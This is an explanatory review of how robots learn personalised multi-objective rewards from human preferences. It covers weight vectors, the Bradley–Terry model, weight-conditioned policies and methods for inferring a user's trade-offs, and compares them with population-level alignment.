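# Personalising a robot's multi-objective reward from human preferences, and how this differs from aligning it to a population

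## What does it mean to personalise a robot's reward?

Personalising a robot means fitting what it optimises to one user. Robots that fetch, clean, drive or assist pursue several aims at once, such as finishing quickly, making little noise, searching thoroughly and keeping clear of people. These aims often conflict, and people disagree about which matter most. Researchers who study personalisation look for ways for a robot to learn how one user would settle these conflicts and act accordingly, preferably without retraining.

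*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a robot may need to carry out the same task differently depending on what the user wants. In one scenario, a user asks a home robot to find an object at midnight, when a child has only just fallen asleep. The robot has to search thoroughly without bumping into anything, because collisions make noise. In another, the user is late for an important meeting and needs an object at once, so speed matters more than avoiding a few collisions.

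### Scores, weights and plans

An *objective* is one thing the robot's behaviour is scored on. In Hwang and colleagues' search task, the robot loses 0.01 for time efficiency at every step and gains 0.1 for house exploration each time it reaches a new spot before the target comes into view. A run's *reward vector* lists the run's total score on each objective. A *policy* is the trained rule that turns what the robot observes into actions, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to earn higher reward.

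Reward vectors alone do not settle which of two behaviours is better, since one may be faster and the other quieter. That takes a *weight vector*: non-negative numbers, summing to one, that express how much each objective matters to a user. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives a single number, the *scalarised reward*, written w·r. For the midnight search Hwang and colleagues suggest weights of 0 on time efficiency, 0.3 on house exploration and 0.7 on safety. For the late user they suggest 1, 0 and 0. (Their list has no objective called quiet. Safety, which rewards staying clear of obstacles, stands in for it.)

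Suppose a robot has two objectives, speed and quiet, and three plans for fetching something from another room. Plan A is fast but noisy, plan B is a compromise, and plan C is slow but quiet.

| Plan | (speed, quiet) | w·r with weights (0.8, 0.2) | w·r with weights (0.5, 0.5) | w·r with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
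| C | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.8** |

Plan B's reward is 0.6 for any weights, because its two scores are equal and the weights sum to one. So A is best when the weight on speed is above 0.6, C is best when it is below 0.4, and B is best in between. The robot therefore doesn't need to know a user's exact weights, since users who put 0.75 and 0.95 on speed get the same plan. Near 0.6, a small error can change the plan, but A and B are then almost equally good by the user's own weights, so the wrong plan is only slightly worse.

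None of the three plans beats another on both objectives. A fourth plan scoring (0.5, 0.5) would be worse than B on both, and no weights would favour it. The *Pareto front* is the set of behaviours that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on another; A, B and C are on it, but the fourth plan is not. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) distinguish the front from a set they call the convex hull, which contains only the behaviours that come out best under some weight vector. A plan scoring (0.7, 0.3) would be on the front, because no other plan matches it on both objectives, but outside the convex hull, because A or B beats it at every setting of the weights.

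Weights are also meaningful only relative to the units of the scores. If an engineer had scored quiet from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the weights (0.8, 0.2) would give A 0.8, B 1.68 and C 2, and the user who cares mostly about speed would get the slowest plan. Research groups also use different conventions for weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a "preference vector" whose entries each range from 0 to 1 and need not sum to a fixed total.

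Even without personalisation, a robot's reward sets a trade-off between objectives, usually one chosen by an engineer. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers assign rewards and penalties to events, train the robot, watch what it does, then adjust the numbers and retrain until the behaviour looks acceptable. They object that the engineer has to guess what other people want, and that the robot must be retrained whenever someone changes their mind. Developers still typically train a humanoid's policy for a fixed objective and freeze it before the robot goes into use, according to Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*. Hwang and colleagues instead pursue a single policy that takes the weight vector as an input, so changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour without retraining.

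### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

Although few people could say that their weight on quiet is 0.7, most can watch two behaviours and say which they prefer. Such an answer is called a *preference label*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used these labels to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

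The feedback format differs between studies. In *RENEW* (2026), a label is 0 or 1 depending on which clip is preferred, or 0.5 for a tie. Hwang and colleagues don't allow ties but let users skip a pair they cannot tell apart. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask only whether a single stretch of behaviour is good or bad.

People are not perfectly consistent, and a robot that treated every answer as certain would go wrong at the first slip. The usual remedy is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats each answer as a chance event whose odds depend on how far apart the two behaviours are in reward. For a user with weights w,

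$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_1)}}{e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_1)} + e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(w\cdot r(\tau_1)\, -\, w\cdot r(\tau_2)\right)}}$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two behaviours, r(τ) is the reward vector of each, and ≻ means "preferred to". The probability of preferring one behaviour depends only on the difference between the two scalarised rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and rises smoothly towards one as that behaviour's advantage grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form of the same model, p₁/(p₁ + p₂), in which each item has a positive "strength" p. Setting p equal to e raised to the reward makes the two forms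 equivalent.

When the user with weights (0.8, 0.2) chooses between plans A and C, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 and the formula gives A a 65% chance. Somebody who cares four times as much about speed as about quiet would still pick the slow plan about one time in three. That seems too erratic, and it happens because the rewards are small. Multiplying them all by ten would raise the gap to 6 and A's chance to 99.8%. The size of the rewards therefore includes an assumption about how reliably people answer, separate from what they want.

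The formula can also be used to learn a reward from labels, by having a program search for the reward that would have made those labels most probable. Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network this way instead of a short list of weights. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is obvious.

A single label gives little information about a user's weights. If a user prefers B to A, this suggests only that speed carries less than 0.6 of the weight. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that asking for an overall verdict forces a person to combine separate judgements about speed, smoothness and damage into one answer. Two people can give the same label for different reasons.

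### Person, situation and task

Hwang and colleagues present the midnight search and the late meeting as examples of diverse human preferences, but the same parent could make both requests within a day. In the two-objective example, that parent's weights are near (0.2, 0.8) at midnight and near (0.8, 0.2) in the morning rush. The weights differ because the situation changes, and they would differ even if everyone had identical tastes.

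When the situation and the task stay fixed, the differences that remain are between people. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring these differences in *RobotEQ 3.0*. They showed ten people the same 1,800 scenes, each with five candidate robot actions that were all socially reasonable, and asked each person to mark the ones they preferred. The choices differed substantially from person to person, partly because the researchers had picked the ten from twenty volunteers for having the most divergent questionnaire answers.

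Disagreement between users also needs to be compared with the disagreement that noise alone would produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two users with the same weights (0.8, 0.2) would give different answers about plans A and C 46% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had each participant judge twenty scenes twice, which gives some idea of how often people repeat their own answers.

The differences are also partly predictable, which is better evidence that they are real. The same study gave vision-language models (which take in images and text) a person's questionnaire profile, covering things such as personality and trust in robots. With the profile, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 73.9 out of 100 at matching that person's choices, compared with 64.1 without it. The higher score uses whichever profile setting worked best for each person, so it is somewhat inflated.

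One person's trade-offs can change with the situation. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who balances travel time, cost and comfort differently from usual on the day of an important meeting. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that this happens constantly for a robot moving about a home, because what people want from it changes with the room, the lighting and who is present. They criticise *Promptable Behaviors* for treating preferences as static, an assumption that Hwang and colleagues state openly in that paper.

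People also differ in how they think the situation should affect a robot's behaviour. Participants in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) described how far a robot's hand should stay from a stove. Seven gave much the same rule: the hotter the stove, the further away the hand should stay. Another wanted the hand at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on. Another agreed with the majority except when the robot was holding a spatula. No fixed number for "distance from the stove" captures any of these rules, and a rule learned from one user may not suit the next.

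Tasks differ in what the robot is supposed to achieve. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, has a task reward for what the robot does and a separate preference reward for how it does it: how hard it presses, how fast its arm moves, and how often it makes new contact with the person. Hwang and colleagues likewise leave success out of the preferences they model, because every user expects the robot to succeed. In slides on the same work, they show one task, "Find an apple", under three weightings of exploration, path efficiency and safety. Changing the task can also change the list of objectives. Their object search has five objectives, while a second task, in which the robot must get as far as possible from where it started, has three, so a weight vector learned on the first has the wrong length for the second.

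Confusing the person's preferences, the situation and the task causes practical problems. If a user once asked for silence at midnight, a robot that mistakes this for a general preference will also move slowly and quietly at noon. The opposite mistake is to conclude that kitchens call for speed because the one person who cooks there is always in a hurry. And if completing the task is treated as just another objective to trade away, a robot that puts enough weight on quiet will stand still instead of doing the task.

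In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction based on who makes the change. Customisation is the user choosing a setting, such as the robot's voice. Adaptation is the robot responding to its surroundings, for instance by adjusting its speaking volume to the noise in a room, which requires no model of any individual. They reserve "personalisation" for a system that infers a lasting model of one person and keeps it up to date, though they acknowledge that real robots mix all three. Researchers in reward learning use the word more loosely, for any fitting of the reward to one user, even when the user simply tells the robot what matters. This looser sense is more useful for comparing methods.

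### One reward for everybody

*Population-level alignment* fits one shared reward to the preferences of many people, so everyone gets the same fixed policy. It is usually done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of aligning language models. *T-POP* (2025) describes the steps: developers fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, train a reward model on responses that people have ranked, and then use reinforcement learning to train the model towards high reward. RLHF also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but to fit one reward function for everybody instead of separate weights for each user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair. A single reward function can treat that disagreement only as noise, even when it reflects a lasting difference in what the two people want. *Personalized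 Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites a growing body of work arguing that one aggregate is not enough when users disagree systematically, though how much any individual loses by the averaging depends on who else is in the pool.

The first question for personalisation is therefore how a robot can learn one user's trade-off from a few answers, a demonstration or a sentence, and act on it straight away. The second is what this gains or loses compared with a shared reward, which has advantages of its own. Kim and colleagues point out that one person supplies only a few, noisy labels, and that a manufacturer with a different policy for every customer would have to validate each one. As a compromise, they propose a small number of rewards, each for a group of similar users.

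The last question is whose preferences should count. The child asleep at midnight is a bystander, someone who is affected by the robot but has never told it what they want. The child's sleep counts in the robot's reward only through the weight the parent puts on quiet, and a parent who is late for a meeting may set that weight to zero.

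## How can one trained robot serve users who want different trade-offs?

A manufacturer could train a separate policy for every weighting users might want, then load each robot with the one closest to its owner's. In the example with plans A, B and C, three policies would be enough, because every weight vector leads to one of those plans. In a real task, nobody knows in advance which weightings will matter. If an engineer varied each weight in steps of 0.1, three objectives would give 66 weight vectors and five would give 1,001, each needing its own training run. Hwang and colleagues reject this strategy because the number of combinations grows too quickly as objectives are added.

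In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang and colleagues instead train a *weight-conditioned policy*, which takes the weights as an input alongside what the robot senses, so that one training run can serve every user. The policy is written π(a | s, w), the probability of taking action a in situation s when the weights are w. They credit the idea to Ask4Help, an earlier system with one adjustable weight, and extend it to tasks with three and five objectives in which the robot sees only camera images.

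### Training on random weights

For the object search, training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a weight vector at random, with every valid vector equally likely, and keeps it until the episode ends.
2. At each step, a frozen, pretrained image network encodes the view from the robot's camera. A small network expands the weights to 30 numbers and passes them through a *codebook*, a table of 30 learned vectors, which turns them into an input for the policy.
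3. The policy combines the image, the target object and the encoded weights, and picks an action: move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, or declare the search done.
4. The simulator scores the step on each objective, and the program computes w·r.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more scalarised reward, averaged over episodes and weights.

The same behaviour can earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in the next, depending on the weights w. A policy that ignored w could at best learn one compromise for all users, so training pushes the policy to use w.

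The codebook seems to matter less than the random weights. In *Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues compared it with feeding in the raw weights. Average success was almost the same (39.6% against 39.3%), though it varied less with the codebook. A simple lookup table of whole-number weights did slightly better than either, at 40.9%. They still prefer the codebook because different whole-number weights, such as (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2, 2, 2), can express the same preference, which makes it harder to infer a user's weights later.

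The robot earns a reward of 10 when it first identifies the target. The program adds this reward to w·r without weighting it, so it is the same for every user.

### What the weights change, including success

Hwang and colleagues trained the policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses from ProcTHOR, which generates floor plans automatically, and tested it over 100 episodes in houses not used in training. In each test, they gave one of the five objectives a weight of 0.5 and the other four 0.125 each. For comparison, they trained five separate policies, one for each weighting.

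| Objective with most weight | Single policy: success | Single policy: average steps | Separate policies: success | Separate policies: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 0.56 | 52 | 0.56 | 52 |
| Path efficiency | 0.65 | 115 | 0.61 | 106 |
| House exploration | **0.68** | 159 | **0.20** | 351 |
| Object exploration | 0.65 | 95 | 0.61 | 138 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 52 | 0.48 | 57 |

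With 100 episodes, a success rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so four of the five rows are effectively ties. Small gaps are also hard to interpret because some baseline figures, such as an unrounded 0.611, can't come from a single run of 100 episodes. The exception is house exploration, where the policy trained for that objective alone used an average of 351 of the 500 permitted steps and found the target only a fifth of the time. It collected far more exploration reward than the single policy, so it had learned to explore but not to find the target reliably.

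This one bad training run doesn't show that separate policies generally fail. Hwang and colleagues suspect that a factor of four may have suited some of the separate policies poorly, and point out that trying other factors would mean retraining them all. The stronger result is that one training run did about as well as five on the other objectives, and can also handle weightings in between.

Changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour. As Hwang and colleagues raised the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.9, the safety score rose and the exploration score fell. In one episode, the robot took a direct but narrow route when path efficiency had priority and a wider detour when safety did.

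But task success also changes, from 0.68 when exploration is prioritised to 0.50 when safety is prioritised, and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. A parent who asks for caution at midnight therefore gets a robot that fails to find the object half the time. This effect is unintended, since Hwang and colleagues treat success as something every user expects.

The way the rewards are defined may explain this. The time penalty grows with every step, and the safety penalty grows with every step the robot spends near obstacles before it sees the target. Ending a search early limits both penalties, even if the robot hasn't found the target, and searches under these two weightings lasted only 52 steps on average. The exploration term rewards longer searches, which find the target more often. Success earns a fixed bonus, but the weighted terms can outweigh it if they are large enough.

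### Walking robots and simulated cars

Weight-conditioned policies have since been used on physical robots, and their designers also try to prevent users' preferences from affecting basic competence. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with three adjustable objectives: following movement commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. Other terms, which encourage proper steps, balanced use of the feet and a normal posture, have a fixed weight. Control got worse when these terms were removed, merged into the three objectives or made a fourth adjustable objective. The robot fell in 6% of difficult simulated runs with the fixed terms, and in as many as 21.8% with the alternatives.

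Mousa and colleagues kept every weight between 0.1 and 0.8 during training, so the policy was never trained to ignore an objective completely. They also added a small reward for acting differently under different weights, because a policy may not use the weights it is given as input.

In simulation, the single policy outscored separately trained specialists on following commands and saving energy, but the stability specialist scored higher on stability. The single policy also fell less often, in 8.4% of runs against 12.6%. Across 100 random weightings, raising an objective's weight usually raised its score (average rank correlation 0.84).

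The same policy then ran on the real robot without further training. In the fairest comparison, the robot followed the same recorded commands under each weighting, with five trials per weighting. Relative to equal weights, prioritising energy cut consumption per metre by 18%, prioritising commands cut position error by 24%, and prioritising stability cut the largest body tilt by 19%. Some effects were much larger at other speeds, up to 59% for tilt, but those trials did not use matched commands. Improving one objective could worsen another. The setting that followed commands most closely used 36% more energy than equal weights. In slow walking, the stability setting kept the body level but missed the commanded speed by 2.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 under equal weights.

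Humanoids show a similar pattern. In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to get up after a fall, with one weight on saving energy and one on withstanding disturbances. Their policy contains five sub-networks, spaced evenly between the two extremes, and the weights determine how much each contributes to the robot's movements. As the weight moved from energy to disturbances, the success rate rose from 62% to 97% and average energy use rose from 463 to 666 joules. Li and colleagues count success as a measure of resistance to disturbances, so they intended some change. Still, a user who chooses the setting that saves the most energy may not realise that the robot will fail to get up 38% of the time. With equal weights, the policy succeeded 76% of the time and used 518 joules, which was better on both counts than a comparison policy with fixed weights (69% and 550 joules).

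The weights can also change while the robot is moving. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid switched between following a speed command and yielding to an outside force when the weights changed mid-run, and it stayed stable. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network, rather than a person, resets the weights as conditions change, while the walking policy stays frozen.

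In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator with adjustable weights on aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A separate reward for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and obeying speed limits had a fixed weight. Changing the adjustable weights produced clearly different driving styles. At one junction, the car peaked at about 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed, and averaged about 2 metres per second with all of it on comfort. But the policy completed only 57% of its route on average, in a setting that ignored traffic lights, so it is far from good enough to carry passengers.

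In all these robot and driving experiments, researchers chose the weights and measured whether the behaviour moved in the expected direction. This establishes that the weights control the behaviour, but not that users will like the result. That depends on finding the right weights for each user.

### A demonstrated style as an objective

Weights can only trade off defined objectives, and some preferences are hard to define. A person may want a robot to approach and pass them in a particular way that no formula for distance or speed describes. To capture such preferences, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, make resemblance to a demonstration a separate objective. Hwang and colleagues also accept demonstrations, but use them only to estimate weights on existing objectives, so anything distinctive about the demonstrated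 path is lost.

In this study's demonstration, the robot drove straight towards a standing person, turned left one metre away, circled the person clockwise and then left for its goal. A single demonstration doesn't show how good other paths are, so the researchers created artificial comparisons. They generated 1,000 versions of the path with obstacles in different places and trained a policy to imitate them. They then ran the policy with increasing rates of random actions, and assumed that a run with less randomness was always better than a run with more. They used these preference labels to fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The model's output became one adjustable objective, alongside keeping away from the person and reaching the goal quickly. Progress towards the goal and avoiding collisions had a fixed weight of one.

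In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 test runs across 33 weightings, so changing the weights doesn't have to lower the success rate. But the task was easier than searching an unfamiliar house, because the robot knew where its goal was. The fixed reward terms were also strong, with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision compared with at most 10 per step for each adjustable objective.

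The training method also mattered. Two simpler weight-conditioned policies with the same rewards succeeded in only 45% and 55% of runs. The better method estimates future reward separately for each objective. It also stores the whole reward vector, so it can reuse old experience by recalculating each episode's reward under new weights.

The policy transferred to two real robots, a Turtlebot and a Toyota assistance robot, and neither collided with anything. The robots followed the demonstrated style less well when the person was walking, which never happened in training. Mousa and colleagues describe their work as the first real-robot demonstration of weights over meaningful objectives, but this demonstration came earlier.

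De Heuvel and colleagues designed the circling path themselves to conflict with the other two objectives, rather than collecting demonstrations from users. A user can immediately turn the demonstrated style up or down, but demonstrating a different style requires a new reward model and a new training run, because the policy learns the style during training.

### Compromises that no weights select

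Suppose plan B scores (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.6, 0.6), while A remains at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). B is then on the Pareto front but outside the convex hull. Its scalarised reward is 0.4 for any weights, and the better of A and C always gets at least 0.5, so no weight vector selects B. As a user's weight on speed rises past 0.5, the robot switches directly from the slow, quiet plan to the fast, noisy one.

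A robot that used A and C on alternate nights would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives, so a user who cares about averages over many nights could reasonably do without B. B is still useful to a parent who needs tonight's search to be reasonably quick and reasonably quiet, because the alternating robot would either wake the child or take far too long.

A non-linear rule can pick B. One such rule measures how far each plan falls below the best available score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and C and 0.3 for B, so the rule picks B. It does so as long as the weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625. De Heuvel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora that applies a rule of this kind,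 weighted maximisation, to robot planning.

Another option is to rank the objectives and set a threshold for what is good enough. If the user requires at least 0.3 on quiet and then wants as much speed as possible, A fails the requirement and B beats C. Surmann and colleagues describe an earlier driving system that used such thresholds and rankings, but they object that these systems usually fix the priorities in advance.

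Linear weighting remains popular partly because it is easy to train with. The total w·r for an episode is the sum of w·r at each step, so the program can credit each action as it happens. A score based on the worst shortfall depends instead on each objective's total over the episode, so the right action now may depend on how much noise the robot has already made. Hwang, Mousa, Li, Surmann, de Heuvel and their colleagues all use linear weighting. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that it misses parts of the Pareto front, and Hwang and colleagues leave non-linear preferences to future work.

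### Learning the objectives from comparisons

Engineers wrote the reward for every objective described so far, except the demonstrated style. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a reward for each objective from preference labels. They state the weights and look for the rewards, whereas Hwang and colleagues start with known rewards and look for a user's weights.

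For each question, a teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a weight vector w. The teacher says which stretch is better for somebody with those weights, or calls it a tie. A neural network learns a reward vector r̂ that makes the answers likely under the Bradley–Terry model, with w·r̂ in place of w·r. The program sums r̂ over each stretch, counting later steps slightly less.

Asking the teacher about the same pair under different weights lets the network separate the objectives. If the teacher prefers A to C under (0.8, 0.2) but C to A under (0.2, 0.8), and both answers are correct, then A must score higher on the first objective and C on the second. A weight-conditioned policy trains on the learned rewards while the teacher continues to answer questions, and the program rescores old experience whenever the reward model improves.

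Mu and colleagues prove two results that assume a perfectly consistent teacher. Comparisons under every possible weighting recover all the behaviours that some linear weighting would choose. Comparisons on one objective at a time, such as "which is faster?" and "which is quieter?", recover the whole Pareto front, including a plan like B at (0.4, 0.4). They are sufficient because one behaviour dominates another exactly when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. However, the proof compares every available policy with the others. The algorithm in their experiments still maximises w·r̂, so it would not choose B even if it had learned B's scores perfectly.

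Mu and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm given the true rewards, on three small benchmark problems, an energy storage task and a simulated three-lane highway. Their method roughly matched the true-reward version on two of the benchmarks and covered less of the front on the third, where rewards were rare. It achieved higher average utility on energy storage and the highway. The teacher calculated its answers from the true rewards, so those answers can't have contained better information about what was wanted. The learned rewards probably did better because they were easier to train on. Mu and colleagues suggest that the true-reward version favoured speed early on the highway and had to recover after learning about collisions.

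The calculated teacher, not a human, answered all of these questions. In each round of feedback, it judged 300 pairs under 10 weightings, giving 3,000 labels. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, a person would need two and a half to just over four hours for one round, and training uses many rounds. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such numbers when answers are noisy. In its analysis, the number of comparisons needed to approximate the front grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

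The questions are also odd for a labeller, who would have to imagine someone who weights speed at 0.3 and quiet at 0.7, then judge two clips on that person's behalf. Questions about one objective at a time would be much easier to answer. Several labellers could also share the work, since people who disagree about how much quiet matters can usually still agree on which robot was quieter.

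## How does a robot find out what one user wants?

Hwang and colleagues freeze the trained policy and estimate the user's weights from a demonstration, a set of comparisons or a sentence, all of which are easy for the user to give. With five objectives, there are only five weights to estimate, so a few answers could be enough if the questions are informative and the answers reflect what the user wants.

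### Turning answers into weights

Suppose a robot's new owner is one of two people: someone who favours speed, with weights (0.8, 0.2), or someone who favours quiet, with weights (0.2, 0.8). Before any answers, the program gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. It then shows plans A and C, and the owner picks A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first candidate would pick A 65% of the time and the second 35% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate would give the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

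$$P(\text{favours speed} \mid \text{picks A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.35} = 0.65$$

Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Five in a row bring the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If one of the five answers had been C, the probability would still be 0.86, so an occasional mistaken answer slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

How much each answer changes the probability also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were ten times larger, a single answer would move the probability from 0.5 to 0.998, and one careless click could badly mislead the robot.

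A real owner could have any weights, so a program can sample many weight vectors and keep a probability for each. Hwang and colleagues instead search for the single weight vector that makes the owner's answers most probable. This is simpler, but it can produce weights that are too extreme. If an owner has answered only one question, choosing A over C, the best-fitting weights put everything on speed.

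### Demonstrations, comparisons and sentences

To give a demonstration, a user steers the simulated robot through the task in the way they would like the robot to do it. For any candidate weights, the frozen policy assigns a probability to each action the user took. The program looks for the weights that make the whole sequence most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, w)$$

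where a_t is the user's action at step t and s_t is what the robot had observed by then. The program runs this search from several starting points and averages the results. One demonstration often fits many weight vectors about equally well, however. Somebody who demonstrates plan A could have any weight on speed above 0.6.

For pairwise comparisons, the program fits the weights to the user's preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model. Hwang and colleagues also introduce group comparisons, in which the user compares two sets of runs and the robot uses different weights for each set. This makes the contrast easier to see because a single run depends partly on luck. For example, a cautious robot that happens to start near the target will look fast.

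Each answer to a group comparison also rules out part of the weight space. Suppose one set comes from weights above 0.6 on speed and the other from weights below 0.4. If the user prefers the faster set, the program discards every weight vector with less than 0.4 on speed. After several comparisons, it picks the most probable remaining weight vector.

A wrong cut could discard the user's true weights, so the answers need to be reliable. In their supplement, Hwang and colleagues analyse how larger groups reduce the risk of a wrong cut. If a user picks the wrong run in a third of pairs, a single pair gives the wrong cut a third of the time. With five pairs, and a cut made only when at least two thirds of the answers agree, the chance of a wrong cut falls below 5%. The analysis assumes carefully matched pairs, which the random sampling in the experiments only approximates. It also assumes the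 user judges each pair separately, whereas participants gave one overall verdict each time they compared two sets.

To infer preferences from language, Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the task, a definition of each objective and an instruction, such as a request to find something at midnight without waking a child. They asked it to return five weights that sum to one. In some versions of the prompt they asked it to reason first, and in some they included six worked examples from human experts. They also told it that the weights "should be spiked", with the most important objective far above the least important. Spiked weights suit the test scenarios, which each prioritise one or two objectives, but would misrepresent a user who wanted a balance.

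### How accurate were the inferred weights?

Users gave demonstrations and answers for five scenarios, including the midnight search and the late meeting, and human experts set target weights. Hwang and colleagues scored each method by the cosine similarity between its weights and the experts' weights. The similarity is 1 when two weight vectors are identical and 0 when they have no objective in common. The win rates in the last column come from people's judgements of the resulting behaviour.

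| Input | Amount | Runs watched | Similarity to expert weights | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | none | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Pairwise comparison | 50 answers | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Pairwise comparison | 500 answers | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Groups of two runs | 25 answers | 100 | **0.935** | **0.650** |
| Groups of five runs | 10 answers | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
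| Language, with reasoning | 1 instruction | none | 0.614 | 0.600 |

A useful baseline is a robot that asks the user nothing and weights all five objectives equally. Its similarity to the experts' weights is 0.45 if the experts put all the weight on one objective, and 0.63 if they split it evenly between two. It can't be lower than 0.45 because weights are never negative. So after 50 pairwise answers, the robot's estimate was further from the experts' weights than equal weights would have been.

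The program's tendency to overshoot probably contributed. Hwang and colleagues report an index of how concentrated the weights are. For pairwise comparison, the index was 0.8 at every number of answers from 10 to 500, which with five objectives means that a single objective had all the weight. Choosing the wrong objective then causes a large error. Similarity was still only 0.587 after 200 answers.

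It is less clear whether demonstrations and language beat equal weights. They do if the experts' weights were as extreme as in the two cases above. But the experts' worked examples for the language model were less extreme, such as 0.6 on safety and 0.1 on everything else. Equal weights would score 0.71 against that example, the same as the demonstration method's average. This uncertainty doesn't affect the high scores for group comparisons.

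Comparing groups of runs also saves viewing time. Ten answers about groups of five worked nearly as well as 500 pairwise answers, and the user watched 100 runs instead of 1,000. Viewing time falls by less than the number of answers because each group answer requires watching ten runs rather than two.

The language results varied with the prompt. When ChatGPT reasoned before answering, its similarity rose from 0.530 to 0.614, but adding the worked examples as well lowered it to 0.482, even though two of the examples closely resembled test scenarios. With only five scenarios, such differences could easily be noise. Llama-2-70B scored between 0.287 and 0.360, worse than equal weights. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would do.

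### Did people prefer the resulting behaviour?

Five participants judged the behaviour that the inferred weights produced. In each trial, they read a scenario and compared two runs, one with the weights inferred for that scenario and one with the weights inferred for a different scenario, so chance would give a win rate of 0.5. Each participant judged 50 pairs per method, so each method's win rate is based on 250 judgements and has a standard error of about three percentage points.

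By that measure, demonstrations (0.556) and 50 pairwise answers (0.552) were barely distinguishable from chance. Groups of two (0.650) and language (0.600) were clearly better than chance, but the difference between them could be luck. These error estimates are somewhat too low, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other.

Even with the best method, participants chose the wrong run about a third of the time. The inferred weights may be inaccurate, or the policy may not behave differently enough when its weights change. Hwang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include runs produced with the experts' own weights, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

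The study also measures adaptation to situations more than to people, because participants judged which run suited an assigned scenario rather than their own tastes. To test personalisation, researchers would infer each participant's weights separately, then check whether each participant preferred the robot fitted to them over one fitted to someone else.

### Choosing informative questions

Some questions are much more useful than others. In the example with two possible owners, if the owner chooses A over C, the probability that they favour speed rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If they choose A over B, it rises only to 0.58, because A and B are closer in value than A and C for both possible owners. In *active querying*, the program selects the questions that are expected to be most informative.

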